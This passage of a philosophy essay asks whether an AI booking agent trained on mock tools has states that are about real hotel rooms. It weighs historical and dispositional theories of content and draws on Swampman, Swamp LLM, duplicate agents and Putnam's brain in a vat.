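The definition for components still doesn't determine what state B is about. State B contributes to booking rooms by carrying information about the hotel's commitment, but also by carrying information about the record and the message. People's purposes determine what the whole agent is for, but to choose between these contents we still need something like Shea's test, this time applied to success in deployment. If guests get their rooms because state B correlates with an entry in the hotel's system,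 and the staff honour the entries, then state B may be about the entry after all.

People also use the same agent for different purposes. The developer may have designed it to use tools in general, while the travel company deploys it to sell rooms and the customer wants to book one. A thief might use it to find out which stolen cards still work, in which case state B contributes the information that the card is good. If any use creates a function, state B either has all these contents at once or changes content from one user to the next with no change inside the agent. Its content would also change, again with no change inside the agent, if a tester switched the agent from a live service to a mock one for an afternoon. Giving priority to the designer's purpose would avoid this, but the functions would then no longer follow current use, and following current use was the proposal's main advantage.

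Even the makers' purposes don't automatically make the agent's output about hotels. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats a language model as a model in the scientific sense and argues that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic output, which its makers construct. On that account, people mostly use the model to generate fictitious examples of the class. The agent's report of a booking would then be an example of a suitable thing to say, and it would take some further use of the report to make it a claim about a room.

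### Whether the content is only borrowed

One worry about deployment functions is that the content they provide belongs to people, not to the agent. A warning light on a car's dashboard means that the oil is low because an engineer intended it to, and it can be wrong, but nobody thinks the car has a view about its oil. If state B is about a real room only because a company wants rooms booked, the agent may likewise have no view about the room.

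One reply is that the content doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, because state B can do its job badly even if nobody looks at it or knows it exists. A random string of letters that happens to spell a city's name, by contrast, means something only to a reader. But the dashboard light can also be wrong while nobody is looking. The reply shows that the content is real enough to allow for mistakes, without showing that it is the agent's own.

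Theories based on training may be open to the same objection. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that a language model's selection history is connected to the world only through human raters. On this view, historical theories of content are credible for animals, which eat or go hungry depending on whether they get things right, but lose that credibility when the test is whether some text satisfies a reader. Cojocariu proposes instead that grounding begins in an organism's felt encounters with things, before it has language. By that standard, a booking agent would lack grounding however it was trained, even if its reward depended on real hotels.

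The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* places fewer restrictions on where purposes can come from. A training algorithm optimised the language model, a person optimised the algorithm, and evolution optimised the person. According to the post, a theory of meaning doesn't need to include this chain. The post does suggest that a purpose can't be disqualified just because it is borrowed, since a baby's liking for sweet things also comes from a process that predates the baby.

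Unlike a dashboard light, a baby changes what it does in response to its own successes and failures. Similarly, the results of a booking agent's actions changed its weights during training, but those results were simulated. When the agent uses a live service, the results are real but no longer change its weights. If an agent were trained on completed stays, real results would change its weights, and the case for saying that its content about rooms was its own would be much stronger. For a frozen agent, the purposes of the people around it may be enough to make "booked" mistaken when there is no room, but they are poor evidence that the agent itself is trying to get anyone a room.

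## The dispositional reading of success semantics

A frozen agent's bookings leave no trace in its weights, but they still get guests into rooms or fail to. On the dispositional reading, that may be enough to give its states content about hotels, because content depends on what would make the agent's present actions succeed. The argument for real-world content runs as follows:

1. State B's content is the condition under which the actions it tends to cause would fulfil the desires it combines with.
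2. Once the agent is deployed, those actions fulfil its goal only if a hotel has really reserved a room.
3. Therefore, state B is about real reservations, however the developer trained the agent.

This conclusion would restore the usual link between being right and succeeding, which the narrow historical reading reversed for deployed agents. It also fits the way people treat objects whose use has changed. Nanay (2010), in *A Modal Theory of Function*, cites the Slinky, a toy coil that "walks" downstairs. Its designers intended it as a tension spring in a device for measuring horsepower on battleships, but that doesn't affect its present function. Perhaps an agent's practice on fictional hotels matters as little. But a Slinky's function depends on what its owner wants, and premise 2 requires a goal that belongs to the agent.

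### Where the agent's goal comes from

In the running example, the agent's goal is whatever state D is a desire for, so premise 2 assumes that D is already a desire for a real reservation. If D is a desire to read "confirmed", stopping fulfils it even when the hotel has no record of the reservation. We can't use premise 1 to tell which desire the agent has, because it makes what beliefs are about depend on what desires are for.

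Even a desire about real hotels might not make premise 2 true. Suppose state D is a desire that the guest have a bed, and the hotel is half empty in February. A guest whose reservation has gone missing then gets a room at the desk, so stopping fulfills the desire without a reservation.

Whyte's account of basic desires, on which a desire is for whatever reinforcingly satisfies it, can be used to identify the goal. In training, a row in the practice table satisfied state D in this way. But if we combine this history with premise 1, the simulated reward again affects the content of state B, this time through the desire, and B is mistaken about real rooms, as it was on the narrow historical reading.

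A consistent dispositional theorist would ask what reinforces state D *now*. Chandler's version of Whyte's account requires the ending of a desire to make that desire more likely to cause the same action in future. With frozen weights, a new conversation that opens with the same text gives the same probabilities as before:

P(booking call | state D, after a success) − P(booking call | state D, before it) = 0

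The difference is zero whether the last guest got a room, a database row or nothing. No outcome passes the test, so state D isn't a desire for anything. Without a desire, we can't use premise 1 to derive the content of state B. Taken literally, this version of the theory implies that the deployed agent has no content about rooms or rows.

That seems too strict, because a person who lost the ability to learn from rewards would presumably still want her lunch. Whyte could say that lunch reinforced her hunger earlier in life, but this appeals to history, and the agent's history consists of mock bookings. Or he could say that lunch *would* reinforce her hunger if she recovered. This works for her because her own nervous system determines what she finds rewarding. But a developer could resume the agent's training with any grader. The old grader would reward the agent for producing rows, one that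 waited for check-in would reward it for getting guests beds, and one based on customers' ratings would reward it for pleasing customers. Nothing in the frozen agent determines which grader the thought experiment should use.

### Learning within a conversation

The agent's behaviour can still change within a conversation. Suppose an office manager asks for rooms for six colleagues, one at a time. After the first booking, she writes that the hotel's own email has arrived. Suppose the agent had a 0.90 chance of using the same tool in the same way for the next colleague, and her message raises it to 0.97. This increase satisfies Chandler's condition as worded, even though no weight has changed.

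This case has an advantage over training, where the agent's perception had no effect on what was reinforced. Within a conversation, the agent's response to evidence reinforces its behavior, so we can ask what it would do if it could see the hotel's records. If it saw that a tool's bookings never reached the hotel and stopped using the tool, even though the tool kept returning "confirmed", then the message alone would not satisfy the agent.

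The manager's email is also only text, so a simulated customer in the sandbox could send the same words and raise the probability by the same 0.07. A language model may also repeat an action just because it appears earlier in the conversation, whether or not it worked. To rule this out, a researcher would need to compare the agent's next call with the call it makes after the manager reports that the booking failed.

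Most customers want only one room, so the conversation ends before there is another booking to reinforce. It would be strange if state D were a desire for a room only when a customer had several colleagues to accommodate. Also, an agent that abandons the faulty tool must already have been disposed to treat a missing record as a failure. Its adaptation would be evidence of a goal it had when the conversation began, perhaps from reading about hotels before its tool training.

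Premise 2 is much easier to defend if the goal is the customer's or the company's, as it is for deployment functions. But then the argument brings in the room by appealing to what people want, and relies little on the agent's own dispositions.

### Changing only the address

A small experiment shows a separate problem with Premise 1. An engineer gives a frozen agent the same request twice, with the random choices in its output fixed. The booking tool returns the same text both times, down to the confirmation number. The only difference is that the tool sends its calls to a practice server in one run and to a live booking service in the other. The address is in a configuration file that the agent never reads. The agent's internal activity, including state B, is the same in both runs, and so is its report.

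If the agent's actual environment determines what counts as success, state B is about a row in the first run and a hotel room in the second, even though nothing in the agent has changed. If the company alternated requests between the two servers, state B's content would alternate too.

Philosophers are used to the idea that content depends partly on surroundings. But in Burge's slow-switching cases content changes over years, whereas editing the file changes it at once, before the agent has dealt with any hotel. The difference in content also doesn't help explain the agent's behavior, which is the same in both runs.

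The problem is worse if the company means to switch to the live service but leaves the practice address in the file. The agent then tells 200 customers that they have rooms, but its calls only add 200 rows to the practice table. If success is whatever counts as success on the server that received the calls, state B was correct 200 times, even though none of the customers has a room. The theory can still account for errors within an environment, such as a bug that blocks the row or a hotel that loses a reservation, but not for the error of acting in the wrong environment.

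The problem would disappear if state D were a desire for a real room in both runs. State B would then have the same content in both, and that content would be false whenever the calls went to the practice server. This result is sensible, but it requires a desire whose content doesn't come from the present environment, and neither current reinforcement nor adaptation within a conversation supplied one.

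Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, links the difficulties of all ahistorical theories of this kind to their reliance on dispositions in whatever produces or uses a representation. The changed address gives one reason to worry about such dispositions. An agent's disposition to succeed depends on what receives its calls, just as a key's ability to open a door depends on the lock. The theorist therefore has to say which surroundings count, and the natural answer is the *normal* ones.

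A dispositional theorist can't define normal surroundings as those in which selection took place, as a historical theorist can. Defining them as those in which state B is correct would be circular, since it would assume the content in question. Philosophers of biology have faced much the same problem in trying to say what a heart is for without mentioning its evolutionary history, so their definitions are the obvious ones to try.

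### Propensities and natural habitats

Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, propose that functions are dispositions. Just as a glass is fragile even if it never breaks, a bee's sting has a function although most bees never use theirs. On their account, a trait has a function if it gives a creature a propensity that improves the creature's chances of survival in its *natural habitat*. They tentatively extend this to artefacts, where the propensity is to be selected for having certain effects. This selection depends on the ideas of the people now choosing the artefact, not those of its original designer.

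On this reading, the agent's state B is about whatever it has to indicate for people to keep the agent. During training, the developer favours versions that leave the right rows, and the agent has worked only in the sandbox, so state B is about rows. When a creature's surroundings change suddenly, Bigelow and Pargetter let "natural habitat" refer to the old surroundings for a while, and they accept that their theory agrees with the historical one during that time. So on its first day with real customers, the agent would still be reporting rows, and its reports would be false.

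On this theory, the term "habitat" applies to the agent's new surroundings after enough live bookings, though the threshold is vague, and state B is then about rooms. If the developer later returns the agent to a sandbox for testing, the agent is outside its habitat. A fish's gills still have the function of breathing in water when the fish is on the deck of a boat, and state B is likewise still about rooms in the sandbox, so it is mistaken about every mock booking. The theory therefore leaves plenty of room for error, including the misrouted calls, provided that the company misroutes them after the threshold.

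But a thing's natural habitat seems to be where it has been living, which is a fact about its history. Defining the habitat as the setting with the most calls doesn't avoid this problem. The training run in the worked example had about 33,000 episodes, so at 1,000 live bookings a day, live use would overtake it after about 33 days. If the company then ran 5,000 mock bookings every night to check its software, the sandbox would soon be in the majority again. If we counted future calls instead of past ones, what state B is about today would depend on next month's testing schedule.

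Bigelow and Pargetter remark that it is unclear what counts as a domestic animal's natural habitat. It is even less clear for a booking agent, because its developer trains it in one environment specifically for use in another.

They also claim an explanatory advantage, arguing that a propensity can help cause a trait's survival, whereas the trait's origin explains little by itself. *Function, fitness and disposition* (1995) replies that their forward-looking account doesn't address the explanatory problem that led philosophers to historical theories. Both kinds of explanation apply to the agent, but they explain different facts. A tendency to satisfy customers may explain why the company renews its contract, but only the training explains why state B follows the word "confirmed".

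### Nearby possibilities

Nanay's alternative defines functions without reference to a habitat, by comparing *possible worlds*, which are ways things could have gone, some closer than others to what actually happened. A trait has the function of doing something if some fairly close worlds where it does that thing and this helps the organism are closer than any where it does that thing without helping. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because if it pumped, that would help. For artefacts, "helps the organism" becomes "contributes to the user's goals".

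Nanay adopts this definition to avoid a circle in the historical theory. That theory explains what a heart is for by what earlier hearts did, but on the usual view, something is a heart because of what it is for. The modal definition refers only to the individual heart, so two things of the same kind can differ in function. Nanay accepts that paddling may be a function of the swimmer Michael Phelps's feet, though not of other people's. Similarly, a copy of the agent in a travel company might have functions that a copy in a sandbox lacks.

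Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, turns the definition into a theory of content, on which a state represents something if carrying information about it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Like Nanay's version of success semantics, this theory does not cover beliefs, so applying it to state B goes further than Nanay does. If we apply it with a user's goals in place of fitness, it gives a better result for the agent's first live booking than natural habitats do. The customer would benefit if the agent had information about her room, so state B can be about rooms from that first booking. During training, the user is the developer, who wants the right rows and has no use for hotel rooms, so state B is about the rows.

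The later sandbox test is a harder case because the answer depends on which possible worlds count as close. Nanay discusses an eye in pitch darkness. We should consider what the eye would do in light if it is in a bedroom with the lights off, but probably not if every photon in the universe had vanished. The sandbox seems more like the bedroom, since it differs from a live service only in its address. If so, State B would still be about rooms during the test, but it would be mistaken.

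For Nanay, however, which worlds are close enough to consider depends on the explanatory project. Someone predicting how the agent will treat customers has reason to vary the address, while someone studying how it passes a test on this server has reason to hold the address fixed. The changed-address experiment therefore has no single correct answer, because state B is about rooms for the first person's purposes and about rows for the second's.

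Artiga (2014), in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, considers this dependence on explanatory projects fatal to a theory of content. Explanatory projects belong to people with thoughts and aims, so using those projects to explain what thoughts are about is circular. Restricting them to scientific projects doesn't help, in Artiga's view, because scientists are interested in the effects they already regard as functions. A theory that covered only AI agents could avoid the circularity by taking human thought for granted. But the agent's content would then depend on the interests of whoever was studying it, which is a weak basis for concluding that the agent itself is thinking about hotels.

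Artiga also argues that the definition lets functions be lost and regained too easily. If someone's optic nerve is damaged, then in the closest worlds where the retina responds to light, the nerve is still damaged and the response does no good. The retina would therefore have no function until the nerve recovered. Similarly, if the link between the booking service and the hotel failed for an afternoon, the booking agent's State B would still indicate that the service had a record, but this would no longer help anyone. Indicating the record would therefore stop being State B's function until an engineer repaired the link.

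Indicating that a room is free and waiting would still help the customer, so state B could keep that function and be mistaken, which is the result we want. But indicating that the hotel hadn't oversold, or that the guest would sleep well, would also help. State B therefore has the function of indicating those things too, unless we rule out the worlds in which it does so as too remote. Artiga makes a similar objection, developed from one by Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg, that the theory gives traits functions they have never been able to perform. The theory allows for error, but perhaps far too much of it, because the agent could be wrong about anything a customer would like to know.

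Nanay's theory handles cases where a correct representation leads to a bad outcome well. Someone who catches a hand grenade has represented its position correctly, even though catching it kills him, because in nearby worlds the same information would have let him duck. Similarly, if the agent books a non-refundable room for a customer whose trip falls through an hour later, she loses $240, but state B was not mistaken about her reservation.

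### Contributions to a goal

If a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar, the new trait is useful before natural selection has had time to favour it. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, conclude that such a trait has a function from the start. They define functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Lucky accidents don't count because they aren't regular. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys her office, the headache saves her life, but saving people from bombs is not a function of headaches because they don't regularly do it.

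A trait must also make its contribution at an appropriate rate in appropriate situations. Digestion slows during hard exercise because the muscles need the blood, and this isn't a malfunction. Similarly, if state B is about rooms, it is false during the later sandbox test because no hotel is holding one. But the agent may still be working properly, just as a healthy eye can be deceived by a visual illusion.

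Under this definition, state B could also have the function of indicating reservations as soon as the agent makes its first live booking, just as the bacterium's new trait has its function from the start. The success of that booking is not an accident, because the developer built the mock tool to match the live one. During training, state B regularly helps produce rows that match the target, and the sandbox is an appropriate place for that.

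But an agent has no offspring, and it isn't obvious that it has any interest in survival, so the goals have to come from somewhere else. Dong and Piccinini intend their account to cover tools, which contribute to the goals of the people or animals that use them. The 200 misrouted bookings are errors relative to the company's goals, but the same calls are a success relative to the goals of an engineer who is testing the practice server. An organism's survival helps determine which situations are appropriate for its stomach, but for an agent the answer varies with the user, as it did for deployment functions.

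Organisational theories, which Dong and Piccinini regard as mostly compatible with their own, might give the agent a goal that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. On these theories, a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part, as the heart does for the body. A booking agent earns commissions that pay for the servers it runs on, so one could call its surroundings normal when its commissions cover the server bill. But if the company requires it to pass a sandbox test before every release, mock bookings keep it running too. Managers also decide whether to pay for the servers, and they could keep paying out of habit even if the commissions stopped.

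Perhaps we can identify an agent's goal from how it responds to obstacles. Tugby, in *Teleology*, suggests that a thermostat is arguably a goal-directed system whose metal strip has the function of gauging temperature. If somebody opens a window, the thermostat turns on the heating. The booking agent also adjusts, by trying another card when the tool rejects the first or another date when the hotel is full. If its goal is a real reservation, though, it should also respond when the reservation is missing. An agent that stops at "confirmed" doesn't do this, so one that checks with the hotel, finds no booking and tries again has a better claim to be pursuing a reservation, even if it trained only on mock tools.

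This is probably the most promising way to support premise 2 without appealing to history, but it faces the familiar problem that the same behaviour can fit different goals equally well. If someone holds a lamp near a thermostat, it turns off the heating in a cold room. We call that an error because we want the room warm, but the thermostat's behaviour fits the goal of keeping its metal strip at 20 degrees just as well. Tugby thinks traditional attempts to define goal-directedness face serious problems. The more careful booking agent raises the same difficulty. If an engineer redirected its lookup to a practice server that imitated the hotel's reply, it would stop there too, so its behaviour fits the goal of getting that reply as well as it fits the goal of booking a room.

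## Swampman, duplicate agents and the brain in a vat

If an agent's present behaviour fits two goals equally well, which goal it has may depend on its past. Philosophers have tested this idea with Swampman, an imaginary creature that behaves just like a person but has no past. AI agents allow a more realistic test, because two training runs with different histories can end in identical weights.

### Davidson's double

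In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell it apart from Davidson.

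Davidson concludes that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends because he has never met them, and he can't mean anything by "house" because he didn't learn the word in a setting that would give it a meaning. In a footnote, Davidson allows that an object produced artificially or by accident could think, and says that Swampman only needs time to acquire a causal history.

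Davidson held that people's past dealings with things dispose them to respond to those things, and that these connections constrain what their words and thoughts are about. Someone can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but he thought that all thought and language must rest on some direct connections. A booking agent has only ever exchanged text with people and programs, so it may not have enough direct connections. This argument doesn't depend on natural selection or reward.

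The historical reading of success semantics also implies that Swampman has no thoughts, at least at first, which many people find hard to believe. The dispositional reading avoids this problem. If Swampman wants aspirin and walks to the corner, the walk succeeds if the pharmacy is open, so the state that causes the walk is about the pharmacy even if he came into existence ten minutes ago.

### Accepting that Swampman has no thoughts

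Millikan described a similar accidental double in 1984, three years before Davidson, and reached the same conclusion. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 1996) defends that conclusion with two arguments.

One of Millikan's arguments concerns what she calls *real kinds*, groups whose members resemble each other for a reason, so that studying some of them tells us about the rest. Humans form a real kind because of their shared descent. Swampman and Davidson form another because they have the same inner structure, and someone who examined Swampman could infer that Davidson speaks French with an accent. But no real kind includes both Swampman and the rest of us unless it also includes every other physical object, so human psychology doesn't apply to him. His organs don't have functions either. Millikan remarks that if his brain would make good soup, that is as much its function as thinking.

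Shea replies that humans are also physical objects, and that what we know about how they fall off cliffs applies to Swampman too. Millikan has to explain why generalisations about content should depend on descent when those about falling do not.

Millikan's other argument is against the dispositional reading. Suppose Swampman's thought is about Davidson's wife because he is disposed to respond to her. He is also disposed to respond to anyone who looks like her, so we have to say which possible encounters count. If encounters with any actual person count, the object of his thought depends on whether she has a double in Australia, since he could travel there. We would also have to decide whether to count encounters where he has glasses or a telescope, or is at a magicians' convention.

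We can't count only Swampman's dispositions under normal conditions, because he has no earlier conditions from which to work out what is normal for him. The conditions of human life in general don't help either, because people's abilities differ with their training. Millikan, for example, can tell a beech from an elm at some distance but finds it harder to tell an elm from an ash. She concludes that without history, dispositions can't place any limits on reference.

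The changed-address test raised the same difficulty for booking agents because it left open which surroundings were normal. A trained agent has a history that could settle this. But if its normal conditions are those in which its abilities formed, they are the sandbox's. Millikan's argument may defeat the dispositional case for real-world content, but it offers no other case for such content in an agent trained on mock tools.

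Neander also denies that Swampman has thoughts, and tries to explain why we are tempted to disagree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument, anything in nature as intricate as an eye results from some process of design, including natural selection. We are used to inferring functions from that kind of intricacy, so we wrongly infer them in the imaginary case of Swampman too. Millikan and Neander both think that a Swampman with thoughts seems possible but isn't. Similarly, people in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H2O, although such water is impossible.

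Some of the resistance comes from beliefs about consciousness. If Swampman sees red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske denies that consciousness depends only on a creature's present inner state, so he can deny that Swampman has either experiences or thoughts. Neander holds that a being could be conscious without having states that are about anything. This difficulty matters less for state B, because the argument that it has content doesn't depend on what the agent feels.

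Shea accepts the awkward conclusion only for simple systems, and explains why with two machines that come about by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches a little too far to one side, so the objects glance off the edge of its hand. If a random change inside Catcher made it behave exactly like Misser, it might now be failing to catch objects, or it might be succeeding at something else. Because the machine has no history, neither description is more correct than the other. Correct representation is supposed to explain success, and misrepresentation to explain failure, so such a machine has no success or failure for a theory of content to explain.

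The argument also applies to booking agents. An agent produced by chance might always reserve one night more than the customer requested. If training had produced it, we could say it was failing, because the extra night would have scored 0. Since it was never trained, we can call this a failure only by appealing to what the customer wants.

Shea's concession is limited in two ways. He leaves open whether a swamp human would have thoughts immediately, because human thought is more sophisticated and may depend on consciousness. And even a simple swamp system would soon acquire content by learning. A child who learns to clap because it makes a parent smile has a new function that does not come from evolution, and a swamp child could acquire the same one.

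### Whether the case tests a theory of actual minds

Papineau argues that it wouldn't matter to the historical theory if Swampman had thoughts, because the theory is a claim about the nature of content in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. If such creatures were common, he says, our explanations of behaviour would depend on something other than history.

Shea thinks this concedes too much. If present properties explained behaviour as well as historical ones, the absence of swamp creatures would not be a good reason to prefer history. The defence therefore also needs the claim that historical content explains more, which Shea supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey includes other objections. Peter Schulte argues that a theory which reduces content to selection can't allow even the possibility of content without selection, and some critics say that cases resembling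 Swampman already exist.

Papineau's defence is riskier for AI than for animals. It works only if duplicates with different histories remain imaginary, and software is easy to duplicate. Copying a model's file doesn't make a Swampman, because the copy's weights still come from the original's training. A real AI counterpart to Swampman would have to get the same weights independently of that training.

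### Swamp LLM and Lucky Pre-Training

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe such a counterpart, *Swamp LLM*. It has never seen any training data, but its random starting weights happen to match exactly those of a language model that has gone through pretraining, instruction tuning and preference tuning. This is as improbable as the lightning creating Swampman. If a model has 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, and each bit is independently set at random and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of a match is one in a number with about 480 billion digits.

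They conclude that the untrained model has no referential grounding. Its states have no causal history connecting them to the world. Without selection or learning, the states also haven't acquired the function of carrying information, so nothing makes the model's outputs correct or incorrect.

This argument depends mostly on Swamp LLM's lack of functions. Once somebody starts using Swamp LLM, its internal activity will correlate with the subjects of the text it processes, just as the trained model's does, so it will soon carry information about them. But that alone doesn't give it the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even a brief period of fine-tuning would start to give it such functions.

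Their other case, *Lucky Pre-Training*, is closer to the booking agent. Both models learn to predict text, but only the first also goes through preference tuning. By coincidence, the second still ends up with the same weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the second model has whatever grounding pretraining can provide, but that the states preference tuning grounded in the first model are ungrounded in the second.

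By the same reasoning, an agent doesn't acquire content about hotels just because live training would have given it the same weights. Its content has to come from its actual training, first on human text and then on mock tools. But the match in Lucky Pre-Training is a coincidence, whereas developers design mock tools so that agents trained on them will work with live ones.

### Whether being trained and being designed make a difference

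A simulator-trained agent differs from Swampman in two ways. It has a history, although the outcomes in that history were simulated, and its success with real hotels is not accidental, because people built the simulator to match the service.

Unlike Swampman, the agent has a history that provides a standard for mistakes, so a historical theorist can say that state B is wrong if a bug blocks the row. But this standard comes from episodes that involved only rows. On the narrow historical reading, Swampman has no beliefs when he gets home, while the agent forms a false belief at its first live booking. Swampman's position also improves sooner, because he starts learning from his surroundings at once and an agent with frozen weights does not. The agent's history therefore supports the claim that state B has content but weakens the claim that this content is about rooms.

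The fact that people designed the simulator is more helpful. Engineers might compare the mock tool's replies with those of a live service and correct the mock until they match. Stopping at "confirmed" would then earn a reward partly because live services return "confirmed" after recording a booking, so real booking systems would influence the training through the engineers. By contrast, an agent might learn to book rooms in a hotel-management game whose interface happens to match a live service. It might work equally well with real customers, but its success would be a coincidence, as it is when Swampman greets the right people by name.

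Copying also helps to meet Shea's condition that a correlation should hold for a single reason in old and new cases. Someone who has counted the rings of a few trees can correctly judge that a trunk with 42 rings is 42 years old, even if they have never seen one with exactly 42 rings before. An agent's first live booking could be a new case in the same way.

Millikan counts chairs and 1969 Plymouth Valiants as rough real kinds, and mock and live booking systems may form one too, since engineers modelled the mock systems on the live ones. But a real kind supports inferences only about certain properties. A student who dissects one bullfrog learns a great deal about bullfrogs, but can't predict from it how many spots the next one will have. Similarly, practice bookings can teach an agent about confirmation numbers and rejected cards, which the engineers copied, but not whether a night clerk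 will give away a guest's room, which they left out. This copying therefore supports general content about booking records, but not about a hotel keeping a room free.

A historical theorist could also appeal to the developers' intentions. Shea notes that functions based on deliberate design also depend on history, because somebody must have designed or adopted the system for the purpose. If developers built the agent to reserve rooms, that purpose is part of its history. But then, as with deployment functions, the content comes from what people wanted from the agent rather than from its learning.

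### Two agents with the same weights

Ordinary training can produce two agents with identical weights and different histories, without an accident like the lightning strike that creates Swampman. The training update depends on the starting weights, the text of the episodes, the random choices and the rewards. If two runs agree on all of these and the hardware adds no randomness, they will end with the same weights, even if one used real tools and the other used simulated ones.

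Suppose a company trains an agent on a mock booking service and keeps a complete log. It then persuades real hotels to offer rooms with the same names, prices and confirmation numbers. It repeats the training from the same starting point, but now each successful call reserves a room, and the grader checks the hotel's own records. The hotels release the room after each attempt so the next one starts from the same position. Where a bug stopped the mock service from recording a booking, the hotels don't make the reservation. The rewards are the same in both runs, so the company ends up with a mock-trained agent and a live-trained agent whose files match bit for bit.

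The order of the runs matters. If the company had trained on the live service first and then replayed the recorded replies in the mock, the mock-trained agent's history would also have depended on real hotels.

Each agent now makes one live booking for a customer and one mock booking in a sandbox that uses a copy of the practice database. The tools work properly and return "confirmed" every time. The readings give these verdicts on state B:

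| Reading | Live-trained agent, live tool | Live-trained agent, sandbox | Mock-trained agent, live tool | Mock-trained agent, sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, narrow: whatever earned the reward in training, a hotel's room or a practice row | correct | mistaken | mistaken | correct |
| Historical, general: a booking in whatever system the tool addresses | correct | correct | correct | correct |
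| Dispositional: success depends on the agent's present surroundings | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Dispositional: live service counts as the normal surroundings | correct | mistaken | correct | mistaken |

The narrow historical reading is hardest to accept when the agents use a live tool. Suppose two sisters book rooms at the same hotel, each through a different agent, and both get their rooms. On this reading, one agent's state B was correct and the other's was mistaken. If the company lost the record of which agent was which, no one could tell which had been mistaken by examining the agents or the hotel.

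Differences like this are not absurd in themselves. In Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, the twin planet in the slow-switching cases, someone could be physically identical to a person on Earth and still mean a different liquid by "water", because she learned the word from different samples. Davidson discusses the story and accepts this conclusion. Likewise, a traveller newly arrived on Twin Earth is mistaken in calling the liquid there "water", even when it quenches his thirst.

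But "water" is a word for a particular stuff, whatever that stuff turns out to be made of, and "booking" doesn't seem to work that way. A child who has only seen plastic chairs isn't wrong to call a wooden one a chair. Nothing in the mock-trained agent's experience tied state B to what is special about practice tables, so the comparison with chairs seems better, and it favours the general description.

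That description also has an implausible result for the live-trained agent in the sandbox. This agent was rewarded only when a hotel really held a room, so if any agent has learned to represent rooms, this one should have, and a mock tool should be able to fool it. But on the general reading the agent is right about the mock booking too, so rewarding it for real reservations added nothing to what state B is about.

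We could give the live-trained agent the narrow content and the mock-trained agent the general one. State B would then be correct except when the live-trained agent used the sandbox, which is perhaps the most natural set of verdicts. But the argument for generality applies equally to both agents, since neither had to tell a mock tool from a live one. To treat them differently, we would need a reason why a hotel's commitment is a better stopping point for an explanation than a row. People care much more about the commitment, but the training calculation doesn't reflect this.

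In the table, the general historical reading and the dispositional reading based on present surroundings give the same results. They differ on misrouted calls only if we describe "booking" more strictly than the table does, but they clearly differ on a third agent that got the same weights by chance. The historical reading would give that agent's state B no content, while the dispositional reading would treat it like state B in the other two agents. So for agents that people actually train, the choice between these readings may matter less than how we describe success.

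If live service counts as normal, both agents are right about real rooms and wrong about practice ones, which suits a travel company. A deployment function set by the company would give the same results. But neither agent's weights make live service normal, and a company that used the same weights only to test its software would have reason to treat practice as normal instead.

### The brain in a vat

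If state B is about rows while the agent is in the sandbox, training didn't reinforce a long series of errors. Putnam reached a similar conclusion about brains in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. He imagined brains that have always lived in a vat, connected to a computer that gives them the experiences of ordinary life. He also supposed that the machinery came about by chance, so no programmer's knowledge of trees could connect the brains to trees.

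Putnam argued that when such a brain thinks "there is a tree", its thought isn't about trees, because it has never had any contact with them, even indirectly. At most, the thought is about the simulated image or whatever in the program produces it, so the thought may be true. For the same reason, the brain can't think that it is in a vat, since its word "vat" isn't about real vats. Likewise, an agent whose words all got their content in the sandbox couldn't think that it was in a sandbox.

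Success semantics can reach a similar result without Putnam's causal account of reference. Suppose someone removes a woman's brain and connects it to a program that responds to its commands exactly as her body and surroundings did. Under the 2024 revision of success semantics, which is based on sensory inclinations, her expectation that a small red object will taste like a cherry is now correct if the program supplies the taste when she tries to bite.

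The two accounts disagree about how quickly this happens. On a causal and historical view like Putnam's, a woman who entered the vat last night still has thoughts about cherries this morning, and they are false. On the revised theory, her simplest representations are about the program as soon as it is running, because the program now determines whether her behaviour succeeds.

A booking agent making its first live call after training on mock tools is like a brain leaving the vat. If someone gave one of Putnam's brains a body and stood it in a forest, its first thought of "tree" would still be about the program, so it would be false. Under the revised theory, its simplest representations would be about the forest immediately. Similarly, the narrow historical reading implies that the agent's representation of its first real booking would still be about the mock tools, and so would be false.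 The dispositional reading, which is based on present surroundings, implies that the agent's simplest representations would be about the real booking immediately.

But the agent is less isolated than Putnam's brains. Before it used the mock tool, it learned from text written by people who had stayed in hotels, and people who knew about hotels built the tool. A closer comparison would be a brain that grew up reading letters from outside before it entered the simulation. When that brain thinks "there is a tree", it could be using an idea of real trees that it got from the letters, and in that case the brain is mistaken.

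### Whether a mock booking is something real

The philosopher David Chalmers defends *virtual realism*, the view that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of data structures in a computer, with real effects. The row in the practice table exists, uses memory, and can cause the program to reject a second request for the same room. If state B is about the row, it refers to something as real as a file on a laptop.

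*Virtual fictionalists* accept that the data exist but deny that the virtual objects do. On their view, a mock booking is a booking only within a story, just as Sherlock Holmes is a detective only within a story. The database row for the booking is a prop, like a tree stump that children agree to count as a bear in a game of make-believe.

This is a reasonable description of what the engineers are doing, since they know the hotel doesn't exist and treat the row as if it were a reservation. It is harder to apply to the agent. Children who run from the stump know it is a stump, and they can pretend it is a bear only because they got the idea of a bear from somewhere else. An agent that can't tell the practice service from a real one isn't pretending. If its idea of a booking came from human text, it is more like a child who mistakes the stump for a bear. If the idea came only from the sandbox,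 the agent has no outside idea to pretend with, and Chalmers's description seems more accurate.

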